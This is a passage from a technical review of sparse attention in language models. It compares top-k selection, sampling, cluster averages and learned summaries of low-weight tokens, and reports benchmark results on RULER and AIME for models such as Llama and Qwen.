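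The tokens that are always kept make such tests easier to pass. In Oskin's measurements of Mistral-7B, sinks and the last 65 tokens together held about 80% of the attention mass, so a method that keeps both starts with most of the weight. Keeping them is sensible in practice because models do badly without their sinks. But keeping 256 tokens means keeping a quarter of a 1,000-token text and only 0.2% of a 128,000-token one, so the share of the text read at the same "50×" setting can vary greatly with its length.

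### Exact and approximate selection

Exact top-k selection saves little work, because the program still has to score every token. It is useful as an experiment, since it separates the effect of removing small weights from the effect of choosing the wrong tokens. A practical method has to estimate which tokens will score highest, for example from compressed copies of the keys.

Later in 2026, many of the same researchers compared the two approaches in *Stratified Sparse Attention* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026). They again used a setting of 50×, with 128 sink tokens and 128 recent tokens always available. The table gives scores on RULER-HARD with texts of 128,000 tokens.

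| Model | Dense | Exact top-k | Approximate top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 81.5 | 71.9 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.5 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, about half of the total loss came from dropping the small weights, and the other half came from imperfectly selecting which weights to keep. A failed test of a practical method therefore does not prove that the small weights mattered.

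The loss also depended on the task. With exact selection, Llama's score for finding one entry among many similar ones fell from 67 to 32, while its score for following a chain of variable assignments did not fall. An average over several tasks can therefore hide a large drop on one of them.

A threshold keeps an unpredictable number of tokens, while top-k keeps a set number but removes an unpredictable amount of the total weight. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 2,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.001 removes all of them, while top-k at 2% keeps 40. If the head instead gives nearly all its weight to three tokens, the threshold keeps only those three, but top-k still keeps 40. A test result is hard to interpret without at least one of two figures, the number of tokens kept or the total weight removed.

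### What dense reading of the prompt hides

In these tests on long texts, the model processes the prompt with dense attention and switches to sparse attention only when it starts generating output. Information from dropped tokens can therefore still reach the output through other tokens. Suppose a prompt mentions early on that a key is in a blue box, and much later that the blue box is in the cellar. While the model processes the second sentence, heads can add information about the key to the vectors at "box" and "cellar", partly through small weights. The KV cache then stores keys and values computed from these vectors. When the model answers a question about the key, a head can drop the whole first sentence and still get its content from "cellar".

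The first token of the answer benefits even more. The model predicts it from the last position of the prompt, so if the model processes the entire prompt with dense attention, sparse attention has no effect on this token. In a test with one-word answers, this token can be most of the answer.

A token that one head drops during sparse generation stays in the cache. Each head selects its tokens again at every step, so the same token may be among the top 2% in another head or at a later step. Success with sparse generation therefore shows that a model can write its answer without using small weights directly, but not that it could have processed the prompt without them.

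The coding test has the same limitation, because most of the context is prompt. Each request to the model contains the whole history of commands and results, and the model adds only about 1,000 tokens before the next request.

Other methods use sparse attention only for reading the prompt, which creates the opposite problem. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) compares several such methods, all of which use dense attention over the complete cache while generating output. If a head skipped an important token while reading the prompt, a head at a later step can still attend to it.

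### Sparse attention over the prompt

In *RBS-Attention*, Song, Wei and Peng (2026) developed a method for the reading stage that requires no retraining. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and estimates each block's relevance from its average key. An average can hide a single relevant token among 127 irrelevant ones, so the method calculates a second score, which is higher for blocks whose keys differ widely. It keeps a block if either score reaches about a fifth of the highest score of that kind. It always keeps the sinks and the most recent blocks.

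On RULER, Qwen3-32B scored 88.65 with this method and 89.52 with dense attention. But the method read an average of 31% of the tokens, which is far more than a few. This share fell sharply as texts became longer.

| Text length in tokens | Read | Dense | RBS-Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 73% | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| 16,000 | 30% | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| 32,000 | 18% | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| 64,000 | 11% | 89.5 | 89.6 |
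| 128,000 | 6% | 80.7 | 80.6 |

The result for 128,000 tokens is the most impressive because the model lost almost nothing at a read of 6%. The reads are approximate, since Song and colleagues estimated them from one example per task at each length.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, needed to read more of the text. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 89.7 with dense attention, 88.4 when reading 11% of the text, 80.3 at 5.3%, 70.5 at 2.0% and 60.4 at 1.8%. Other selection methods scored between 58.6 and 76.9 when reading about 5.3%, so the choice of blocks changed the score by more than 20 points.

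These losses are much larger than those of the Qwen3.5 models that used 2% of the tokens while writing. This fits the idea that models need more of the text while reading than while answering. But the gap may also come from differences between the models, or from the selection method, since selecting whole blocks from estimates is less precise than selecting single tokens by their true scores.

Average scores can also hide losses on the longest texts. *QASparse* (2026), which adapts the number of kept tokens to each query, reports an average RULER score of 89.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above dense attention's 89.10. At the longest of the six text lengths, the method scored 76.2 and dense attention scored 78.0.

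*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a stricter test that used sparse attention both to read the prompt and to write the answer. Only the tokens that the model itself wrote were always kept. On RULER with texts of about 512,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.5 with dense attention, 91.2 when it attended to a sixteenth of the context, and 87.7 when it attended to a thirty-second. The score fell most on a task that required finding one entry among many similar ones, from 99.0 with dense attention to 95.0 with a sixteenth of the context and 76.7 with a thirty-second.

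This is better evidence than a test with a densely read prompt, because standard attention could not use the full text at either stage. However, the model's linear attention layers processed every token, and a sixteenth of 512,000 tokens is still 32,000, more than the complete text in many other tests.

### Larger losses in long reasoning

The clearest failures occur when the model writes a long chain of reasoning. In the second study by Joshi and colleagues, Qwen3.5 models worked on AIME problems with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The scores below are for exact top-k selection, averaged over 16 attempts.

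| Tokens kept | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 66.3 | 54.2 |
| 20% | 63.8 | 49.8 |
| 10% | 59.4 | 47.9 |
| 5% | 55.4 | 42.7 |
| 2% | 48.3 | 36.5 |
| 1% | 42.5 | 31.9 |

With attention limited to 2% of tokens, Qwen3.5-9B lost 18 points on AIME but none on RULER-HARD. One likely reason is that the model reads only the prompt with dense attention, and AIME prompts are short. Nearly all of the context is the model's own reasoning, which it wrote with sparse attention. An error in one step changes the cached keys and values that all later steps use. Another possible reason is that the model attends to fewer tokens when the context is shorter, since 2% of 10,000 tokens is only 200, while 2% of 128,000 is about 2,600.

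Qwen3.5-27B lost far less on the same competition. Its size probably helped, since larger models also lost less under top-k selection in other tests. It could also write up to 65,000 tokens, and it used about 25,000 on average. With a limit of 32,000, a model that needs longer reasoning after losing some of its context may have to stop before it reaches an answer.

There is some evidence that removing small weights can make models write longer answers. *SAS* (2026) reports that models that lose important context tend to write longer, less focused reasoning and reach the length limit more often. *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) also reports longer answers and lower accuracy, and notes that the extra length can cancel the time saved at each step. In the tests of Qwen3.5-27B, however, reasoning on AIME became only slightly longer.

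Removing small weights does the most harm at steps where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* tested Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using sparse attention at only about 15% of the steps. Accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points when these were the steps with the most uncertainty, compared with 1.4 points when the same number of steps were chosen at random. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are easy to predict, and a small error rarely changes them. But where several continuations are almost equally likely, the same error can send the reasoning in a different direction.

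The AIME results also suggest that small weights matter together. Joshi and colleagues' method keeps fewer of the top tokens and fills the freed places with a random sample of the others, weighted to represent the whole tail. At 50×, Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.8 with this method and 48.3 with exact top-k, even though the method had to rely on approximate attention scores. Since the sample leaves out most of the tail's individual tokens, much of the loss under exact top-k seems to come from ignoring the tail as a group.

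### Cutting gradients through small weights

*SUS backprop* (Pankov and Harik, 2025) tested whether most of the small attention weights can be skipped when computing gradients during training. Gradients measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error. A program normally computes them by working backwards through the model's calculations, including every attention weight.

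Their program keeps the connection through a weight α with probability

q = min(cα, 1)

where c is a constant that sets how many connections remain. It multiplies each surviving term by 1/q, so that on average the gradient is the same as before. With c = 30, the program always keeps weights above 0.033. It keeps a weight of 0.0003 with a probability of 0.009, or about once in 111 times, and then counts it 111 times over. Of 900 such weights, about eight survive, and these eight stand in for the full 0.27 of attention mass.

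Pankov and Harik tried this on OPT-125M, a small generative model, with texts of 2,000 tokens. Cutting about 99% of the connections increased the variance of the gradients, meaning their random variation between training examples, by only about 1%. The increase was largest, about 3.3%, for texts of around 200 tokens and shrank with longer texts. Cutting most of the connections in heads that spread their attention widely also caused no noticeable problem.

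The result suggests that a training step can omit almost any particular small weight, but not that it can omit all of them, because the scaling by 1/q preserves their combined effect on average. The model still used every attention weight to make its predictions, so the experiment did not test removing weights from a finished model. Pankov and Harik measured only the gradients and have not yet trained a model with the method, so its effect on the quality of a trained model is unknown.

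## What do small weights carry together, and can a summary replace them?

In the smallest version of GPT-2, six of the twelve attention heads in the first layer spread their attention over recent text, with weights that fall off roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens. If the weights shrink by a factor of e every 50 tokens, even the nearest token gets only about 0.02. Removing almost any one of these weights would have little effect, but together they produce nearly all of the heads' output.

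In these heads, a token's weight is approximately a factor for its distance times a factor for the token itself, divided by the sum of these products over all visible tokens. That sum covers so many tokens that it hardly differs between texts, so each token adds a nearly fixed vector, scaled according to its distance. Together the six heads compute something close to a "bag of tokens", a record of which tokens occurred recently and how often, with little about their order. Neurons in the same layer's feed-forward network use this record to detect, for example, religious texts, or British as opposed to American contexts. Several British spellings among fifty tokens are strong evidence of a British context, even though each is weak evidence alone. A calculation based on the bag of tokens predicts fairly well which texts activate such a neuron, although the individual predicted values are noisy.

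### Tasks that need a count

No small group of tokens shows which word is most frequent in a long text. Suppose a head attends almost evenly to 500 tokens, 300 of them "river" and 200 "stone", with a weight of about 0.002 each. Its output is then about 60% the value vector of "river" and 40% that of "stone", and a later layer can use this to compare the counts. If the copies of "stone" score just 0.01 higher, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all "stone", and top-k attention with k = 10 leaves "river" out of the output entirely. Ten tokens drawn at random would include, on average, six copies of "river" and four of "stone".

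*MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) found that exact top-k attention stayed accurate at finding a hidden fact but lost much of its accuracy on two RULER tasks that require counting words. In some layers, the top 20% of tokens held only 70–80% of the attention mass, and dropping the other tokens changed the output by 15–20%.

Counting does not always suffer, though. Desai, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *vAttention*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 32,000 tokens. With exact top-k attention at a read of 10%, its score for finding the most frequent words was 93.17, the same as with dense attention. (The other counting task gave no information, because the model scored 1.6 on it even with dense attention.)

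In *OpenAttention*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an even more drastic test with the same model. After it had read the prompt, they deleted everything from the cache except the first 4 tokens and the most recent 2,044. The frequent-word score fell only from 93.3 to 88.3, while the score for finding one entry among many similar ones fell from 100 to 5. The model had read the whole text with dense attention, so the remaining vectors may already have contained some information about the counts. Word frequencies in 2,000 tokens can also resemble those in the full text. A counting task needs many tokens but may not need any particular ones, so a sample or an average might replace them.

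### Four treatments of the tail

After reading the tokens it keeps, a program can discard the rest, sample them, replace them with one average token, or group them into clusters and replace each cluster with its average token.

vAttention, a method by Desai and colleagues, keeps the high-scoring tokens and adds a random sample of m of the N remaining tokens. It counts each sampled token N/m times so that the sample represents all N. MagicPIG is more likely to sample high-scoring tokens. It gives the query and every key many hash codes, which similar vectors tend to share, and picks a token if its key shares at least two codes with the query. It then divides the exponential of the token's score by the probability of picking that token, to correct for the uneven selection.

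An average token has the average key and average value vector of the tail's tokens. Adding ln N to its score makes it count as N tokens, though the program processes only one.

Yu and colleagues compare these treatments by their weight error. For each treatment, they add up the absolute differences between the exponentials it assigns to tokens and the true exponentials, then divide by the sum of the true exponentials over all tokens.

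| Treatment | Weight error |
|---|---|
| Discard the tail | τ |
| Sample m of the N tail tokens | 2τ(1 − m/N), on average |
| One average token | τ · erf(σ/√2), if the tail's scores are Gaussian |
| One average per cluster | the same formula for each cluster, added up |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the tail, and erf is the error function, which is related to the bell curve. Discarding the tail loses exactly its mass, τ. Sampling omits the whole exponential of each token outside the sample and overcounts each sampled token by N/m − 1 times its exponential. On average, the omissions and the overcounts each total 1 − m/N of the tail mass, and adding them gives the factor of 2.

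Replacing the tail with an average token gives every tail token the same unnormalized weight, the exponential of the average score. Tokens with above-average scores then get too little weight, and the others get too much. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, tokens with above-average scores hold a share Φ(σ) of the tail mass τ. Adding up both kinds of error gives a total weight error of τ(2Φ(σ) − 1), or τ · erf(σ/√2). This is zero when all the scores are equal, 0.38τ at σ = 0.5, and 0.68τ at σ = 1. At σ = 2.5 it is 0.99τ, hardly better than discarding the tail.

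A large weight error can leave the output unchanged. Suppose 10,000 tail tokens have equal scores and identical value vectors. A random sample of 100 has a weight error of 1.98τ but reproduces the head's output exactly. Discarding the tail has about half that weight error, but it changes the output by τ times the distance between the average value vectors of the tail and the kept tokens, which can be substantial. Yu and colleagues warn that their formulas do not show that sampling doubles the output error.

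### How large does a sample have to be?

The risk with a sample is that it misjudges how much mass the tail has. Let r be the standard deviation of the tail's exponentials divided by their mean. For a small sample from a long tail, the typical error in the softmax denominator, as a share of the denominator, is

τ · r / √m

Desai and colleagues use this relationship to choose m. Their program first draws a small sample to estimate r, then calculates how many tokens it must sample to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. For a limit of 5% and a probability of 95%, the condition is m ≥ (1.96 · τ · r / 0.05)².

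With a tail mass of 0.3 and Gaussian scores, this requires about 40 tokens for σ = 0.5, 240 for σ = 1 and 7,400 for σ = 2. The sample must therefore be much larger when the tail contains a few much larger weights than when it is even. The guarantee is also least reliable in uneven tails. It depends on the sample being large enough for its errors to follow a bell curve, and a small first sample will often miss the rare large weights and so underestimate r.

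At a read of 10%, sampling helped Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are averages over seven difficult RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens of text.

| Method | Tail discarded | Tail sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Exact top-k | 87.18 | 88.61 |
| Approximate top-k (HashAttention) | 81.94 | 86.56 |

Dense attention scored 88.74, so exact selection with a sample recovered almost all of the loss. On Mistral-7B, exact top-k alone matched dense attention, so there was no loss for sampling to recover. HashAttention selects tokens by comparing short binary codes for the query and the keys. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stricter count of the tokens read, sampling improved HashAttention by 1.9 points at 10%, instead of 4.6.

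Chen and colleagues also tested an ideal sampler, which draws tokens with probabilities equal to their true attention weights and averages their value vectors. Like exact top-k, it requires every true weight, so it is useful mainly for experiments. Llama-3.1-8B solved arithmetic word problems in texts of about 4,000 tokens that included irrelevant statements.

| Method | Read | 2 operations | 4 operations | 5 operations |
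|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 100% | 87.4 | 71.4 | 26.8 |
| Exact top-k | 2% | 71.5 | 44.0 | 11.3 |
| Ideal sampling | 2% | 88.1 | 72.4 | 27.6 |
| MagicPIG | 2% | 68.3 | 43.5 | 11.7 |

Ideal sampling and exact top-k used about the same number of tokens, but only sampling matched dense attention. This is strong evidence that the small weights mattered as a group in these problems, because a different sample at each step was enough to replace them. With this number of tokens, the practical method did no better than exact top-k, because shared hash codes only roughly indicate which tokens have large weights.

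MagicPIG's results also depend on how the model reads the question. Desai and colleagues tested it on finding one entry among many similar ones. The model scored 94 and 90 on two versions of the task when it read both the text and the question with dense attention and used sampling only to write the answer. The scores fell to 74 and 60 when it also used sampling to read the question. Reading the question with dense attention had let the model find much of the answer before sampling began.

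### Why one average is rarely enough

Yu and colleagues examined two heads of Llama-3.1-8B in detail. Of about 32,000 tokens, 3,562 held 90% of the tail mass in one head and 6,178 did in the other. If the scores were Gaussian, these counts would correspond to a σ of roughly 2.5 and 2.2, respectively. The average σ over all heads was 2.1 to 2.5, depending on the selection method and the read.

When HashAttention selected the tokens, replacing the tail with one average token gave a smaller output error in both heads than discarding or sampling the tail, at every read tested. With exact selection, the average token did best only at low reads. However, it gets too little weight unless all the tail's scores are equal, because the exponential of an average score is smaller than the average of the exponentials. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it gets a fraction e^(−σ²/2) of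 the tail's true mass, which is 88% for σ = 0.5 but only 4% for σ = 2.5. Under that model, one average token could probably improve the output of these heads only slightly.

Clusters help because the scores within each one are more alike. Suppose a tail has 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 and 100 with a score of 3. The exponentials add up to 3,009, and the 100 higher-scoring tokens supply 67% of it. If one average token replaces the whole tail, it has a score of 0.27 and is counted 1,100 times, which gives a total of about 1,440. The higher-scoring tokens then make up 9% of its value vector. With a separate average for each group, both the total and the shares are exact.

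OpenAttention, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, uses 64 clusters for a text of 32,000 tokens at its lowest read. After the model has read the text, the program groups the keys by how they differ in the directions that queries use most. Tokens in a cluster are then likely to get similar scores from any later query. For each new query, the program takes these steps:

1. It calculates each cluster's average score and estimates σ from the stored variances of the keys.
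2. It estimates the weight error that replacing the cluster with its average would cause.
3. It reads individual tokens mainly from the clusters with the largest estimated errors, starting with the tokens that seem to score highest.
4. It replaces the unread tokens in each cluster with one average token.

This grouping reduced the typical σ within a cluster to 1.05, compared with 1.67 for grouping by keys alone and 1.83 for splitting the text into equal stretches. Scores within a cluster still vary considerably, so the extra reading in step 3 also matters.

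### Near-dense scores at a read of 1%

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on the same seven RULER tasks, with texts of 32,000 tokens. Dense attention scored 87.04.

| Method | Treatment of the tail | 10% read | 5% read | 3% read | 1% read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashAttention | Discarded | 81.23 | 71.55 | 63.48 | 48.22 |
| vAttention | Random sample | 83.08 | 68.86 | 55.74 | 36.29 |
| MagicPIG | Hash-based sample | 52.52 | 34.42 | 24.01 | 10.53 |
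| OpenAttention | Cluster averages | 87.08 | 86.82 | 86.83 | 86.30 |

At a read of 1%, OpenAttention scored 86.30, and the next best method scored 48.2. The read includes the cluster averages but not the search for high-scoring tokens, which scans a compressed copy of all the keys. At a read of 3%, OpenAttention also stayed within 0.7 points of dense attention on two other models and on texts of up to 96,000 tokens.

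As in most of the other tests on long texts, the model processed the text with dense attention. It used the sparse methods only for the question and the answer.

Sampling made HashAttention worse at low reads in this table, partly because vAttention used half its read for the random sample and so kept fewer high-scoring tokens. At a read of 1%, the sample had a 0.5% chance of including the largest weight that HashAttention had missed. On longer texts vAttention did better, scoring 40.2 to HashAttention's 28.0 with 96,000 tokens and a read of 3%, so a sample can help when the selection is poor.

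### Missed large weights or lost small ones?

The 38-point gap at a read of 1% may overstate the importance of small weights, because HashAttention's tail also contains large weights that the selection missed. A comparison with exact top-k attention can separate the two effects.

When each method read 1% of the tokens, the tokens HashAttention skipped held an average of 0.286 of the attention mass, compared with 0.092 for exact selection. At least 0.194 of the 0.286 that HashAttention skipped, or about two-thirds, therefore belonged to tokens that exact selection would have kept.

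The accuracy results are similar. In Desai and colleagues' test at a read of 10%, Llama lost 1.6 points with exact top-k and 6.8 with HashAttention, so more than three-quarters of HashAttention's loss came from poor selection. *Residual-Mass Accounting for Partial-KV Decoding* (Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) reports that exact top-k at a read of 1% lowered the RULER scores of two smaller Llama models by 3 to 7 points. The two studies used different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but HashAttention's 39-point loss is far outside this range.

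The differences between tasks also suggest that HashAttention failed mainly because it missed large weights. Its scores for finding one entry among many similar ones, which depends on a few specific tokens, fell from 95 to 12.5 in one version of the task and from 100 to 0 in another. The frequent-word task should have suffered most if the main problem were the loss of widely spread information, but its score fell only from 93.3 to 78.5 when HashAttention read 1% of the tokens.

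Yu and colleagues also used averages with HashAttention's selection in place of their own selector, and without the extra reading that uneven clusters cause. This lets us separate the two causes when 5% is read.

| Task | Dense | HashAttention, tail discarded | HashAttention, tail averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent words | 93.3 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| One entry among similar ones (harder version) | 100.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
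| Average of all seven tasks | 87.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |

The averages recovered about 90% of the loss on frequent words but only a quarter of the loss on finding an entry. Adding OpenAttention's more accurate selector raised the average score to 86.7 and the score for the harder search to 99.5. Much of OpenAttention's advantage therefore comes from finding the large weights, and its averages make up for the small ones.

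The averages are not always enough for counting, either. At a read of 3% and a length of 64,000 tokens, OpenAttention scored 81.7 on frequent words, compared with 88.3 for dense attention. That gap was its largest loss on any task at that length. At 32,000 tokens and a read of 1%, it lost nothing on the same task.

### A summary that changes with the query

Hoshi and colleagues replace the tail with a learned summary instead of average tokens. They train two small networks for each head, one for queries and one for keys. Each network turns a vector into 64 positive numbers, φ(q) or φ(k), so that their dot product approximates the exponential of the score:

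φ(q) · φ(k) ≈ exp(q · k / √d)

The sum of φ(k) over many tokens can then estimate their total mass for any query, without a separate score for each token. A second sum, of each φ(k) multiplied by its token's value vector, estimates what the tokens add to the output. The program calculates both sums once, after reading the prompt. At each step, it subtracts the kept tokens from the sums to avoid counting them twice, then adds the estimate for the tail before the final division in softmax. Unlike an ordinary average, which has a fixed value vector, this summary can emphasise different parts of the tail for different queries.

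Hoshi and colleagues used exact top-k selection in all their comparisons, so only the treatment of the small weights differed. These are their RULER scores at a 1% read.

| Model and text length | Dense | Tail discarded | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 4,000 tokens | 80.3 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 64,000 tokens | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4,000 tokens | 91.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
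| Llama-3.2-3B, 16,000 tokens | 81.6 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64,000 tokens | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.1 |

The summary always recovered some of the loss, from less than a fifth to over nine-tenths. It reduced the output error most in high-entropy heads, where a few kept tokens leave out much of the attention mass. It made the output worse in some low-entropy heads, because there was little mass to restore and the estimate added its own error.

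The results also depended on the task. The learned summary beat discarding the tail in 13 of 16 comparisons on summarising reports and meetings, but in only 6 of 16 on answering questions from several documents. Most of these differences were small, and Hoshi and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. One possible reason is that summarising a document draws on the whole text, while answering a question may depend mainly on whether the kept tokens include the right passage.

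On Wikipedia text of 64,000 tokens, the learned summary lowered the average relative output error from 0.160 to 0.103, even though it typically estimated the tail mass at about a sixth of its true value. The prototype is still slower than dense attention, and it adds networks with 379 million parameters to a model with about a billion.

### Spreading the tail mass evenly

*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* analyses an even simpler summary. It gives the tail an estimated mass q and divides this equally among the dropped tokens:

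estimated output = (1 − q)a + qū

Here a is the weighted average value vector of the kept tokens, and ū is the plain average of the dropped ones. If b is the tail's true weighted average, the error is

τ(ū − b) + (q − τ)(ū − a)

The first part comes from treating all tail tokens alike, and the second comes from errors in estimating the tail mass. If the estimate is exact, only the first part remains.

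The paper proves that this estimate, which divides the tail's share evenly, is correct on average and has the smallest expected squared error if the tail's scores are exchangeable given the kept scores and all the value vectors. Exchangeable means that every assignment of these scores to the dropped tokens is equally likely. Under the same condition, discarding the tail is biased because it always moves the tail's share to the kept tokens. The condition can hold only approximately in real text, since related tokens often have similar scores.

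The estimate worked well on Pythia-70M, a small generative model, when the texts were 128 tokens long and the exact tail mass was used. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better. Dense attention had a perplexity of 94.6.

| Tokens kept | Average tail mass | Tail discarded | Tail mass spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 107.9 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 137.4 | 104.9 |
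| 1 | 0.44 | 763.7 | 177.8 |

With 8 tokens kept, spreading the remaining attention weight evenly over the other tokens removed more than three-quarters of the increase in perplexity. The model used only those tokens' total weight and average value vector, not their individual weights. However, the texts were very short, and calculating the exact total weight requires every token's score, so this version does not reduce the computation needed for scoring.

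A version that needs less computation uses one constant tail mass for each layer, measured in advance. This can be worse than discarding the tail when the true mass varies from query to query. In a model that sharpens images, the tail mass with 16 kept tokens averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Image quality (higher is better) was 31.55 decibels with the constant, 31.99 with the tail discarded and 32.19 with the exact mass. After further training, the constant still did slightly worse, but discarding the tail gave almost the same quality as using the exact mass, apparently because the model had adapted to the missing tail.

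### Do the tail tokens need separate identities?

An average token can introduce error if its total mass is wrong, or if the tokens with larger weights have systematically different value vectors. If weights and value vectors are unrelated within a group, the group affects the head's output only through its total mass and average value vector, regardless of which token had a weight of 0.0003 and which had 0.0001.

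The success of averages suggests that, at least approximately, most tail tokens at a given step matter as a group and the head can do without their separate weights. However, OpenAttention keeps 64 averages for each set of keys and reads individual tokens where the averages seem unreliable, so its results do not show that one summary of the text would be enough.

Tokens must also stay available separately, because a token in the tail at one step can be essential at the next. Yu and colleagues tested SnapKV, which permanently deletes most of the cache after the model has read the prompt. It kept 2,048 tokens, about 6% of the text, chosen by the attention weights they received from the last eight tokens of the prompt. On the harder test of finding one entry among many, SnapKV scored 3, while OpenAttention scored 97 with a read of 1%. OpenAttention used far fewer individual tokens at each step,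 but it could choose them again each time. Models trained with compressed entries, such as DeepSeek-V4, may depend less on separate tokens, but a model trained with dense attention still needs access to them.

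## Can models be trained to attend to only a few tokens?

Models trained with dense attention depend on their small weights at least as a group, so a program that drops those weights has to replace them with a summary or accept some loss. Developers can avoid this by training a model to have fewer small weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large model that selects stored entries before softmax, so that each layer attends to at most 640 of them, even after a million tokens of text. Other researchers have replaced softmax with functions that give exact zeros, or have given heads a way to add nothing without using a sink.

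### Functions that reach zero

Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold t from every score and turns negative results into zeros:

αⱼ = max(sⱼ − t, 0)

The threshold is whatever number makes the weights add up to 1. Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter a between 1 and 2:

αⱼ = max((a − 1)sⱼ − t, 0)^(1/(a − 1))

At a = 2 this is sparsemax, and as a approaches 1 it approaches softmax. The table compares them for three tokens.

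| Token | Score | Softmax | Entmax, a = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.554 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.371 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 0.3 for sparsemax and −0.3 for entmax. No weight can exceed 1, which limits how far below the highest score a token can be and still get any weight. The limit is 1/(a − 1), so sparsemax (a = 2) drops every token that scores at least 1 below the highest, and entmax with a = 1.5 drops every token at least 2 below. The limit is infinite for softmax (a = 1), so it never drops a token.

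*Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, by Correia and colleagues, applied entmax to translation in 2019 and let each head learn its own value of a. Some heads stayed nearly dense and others became very sparse. On four language pairs, the models translated about as well as models with softmax. Because sentences are short, these results are weak evidence about texts with thousands of tokens.

As with exact top-k selection, the program still has to score every token, so exact zeros save little computation. A small change in the score of a token with zero weight also does not change the output, so training gets no direct signal that the token would have been useful.

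### Shrinking small weights in image models

A model can also keep softmax and reduce the small weights afterwards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried this on image classifiers in *Accumulated Trivial Attention Matters in Vision Transformers on Small Datasets*. Each image had 65 tokens, 64 for its square patches and one for the image as a whole. In one example, 62 of the 65 weights were below 0.05, but together they added up to 0.69 of the total attention. The researchers suspected that much of this was noise, for instance from the background of an object.

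In most of their experiments, a weight counted as small if it was at most a tenth of the largest one. They replaced each small weight x with

x′ = s · x² / (sum of the small weights)

where s is a number that the model learns. No small weight is larger than the largest weight, so the new total is at most s times the largest weight. Suppose that 60 small weights of 0.01 hold 0.6 of the attention. With s = 0.5, the starting value, their total falls to 0.005.

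| Model | Dataset | Normal attention | Small weights reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 74.93% |
| ViT | Tiny-ImageNet | 56.45% | 58.77% |
| PiT | CIFAR-100 | 72.31% | 73.52% |
| PiT | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.87% | 58.15% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases. Both datasets are small (CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images), and a model trained on more data might learn by itself to keep noise out of its attention heads.

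Chen and colleagues also tried setting the small weights to zero, and concluded from the Tiny-ImageNet results that these weights are "still helpful". Their numbers don't support this well. With the weights removed, accuracy was slightly above the normal 56.45% at four of five thresholds, and on CIFAR-100 it was above normal at all five. Similar settings often differed by a point or more with no clear pattern, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a large group of small weights can lower accuracy than that any of them were needed.

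### Letting a head attend to nothing

Attention sinks form largely because softmax forces a head to hand out its full weight even when no token is relevant. Adding a constant C to the denominator removes that obligation:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (C + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights then add up to less than 1, and no token receives the remainder. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each head learns its own constant, exp(z), where z acts as the score of an imaginary token with a value vector of zero. Gu and colleagues' extra key worked similarly, except that its score depended on the query, while z is the same for every query.

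A fixed constant loses weight as the text grows, just as a single relevant token does. If z is 10 and all real tokens score 0, the weight assigned to no token falls from 0.96 with 1,000 tokens to 0.02 with a million. The constant works with a million tokens only if something else limits the number of competing entries, as in DeepSeek-V4.

An output gate doesn't have this problem. It multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. When these factors are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that gates cut the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%. The average gate value was about 0.12. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model uses this technique.

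Neither method makes any weight exactly zero, and both change how to interpret a small weight. When the first token's share falls from 47% to 5%, the other tokens' combined share rises from 53% to 95%, but the gate then scales most of this down. A weight of 0.02 with a gate of 0.12 contributes as much as an ungated weight of 0.0024.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to select tokens

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek turned an existing dense model, V3.1-Terminus, into one that attends to at most 2,048 tokens per layer, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Before the main attention runs in each layer, a small extra network called an indexer estimates which tokens matter and selects them.

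The indexer has a few heads of its own. For each earlier token, it computes

I = w₁ · max(q₁ · k, 0) + w₂ · max(q₂ · k, 0) + …

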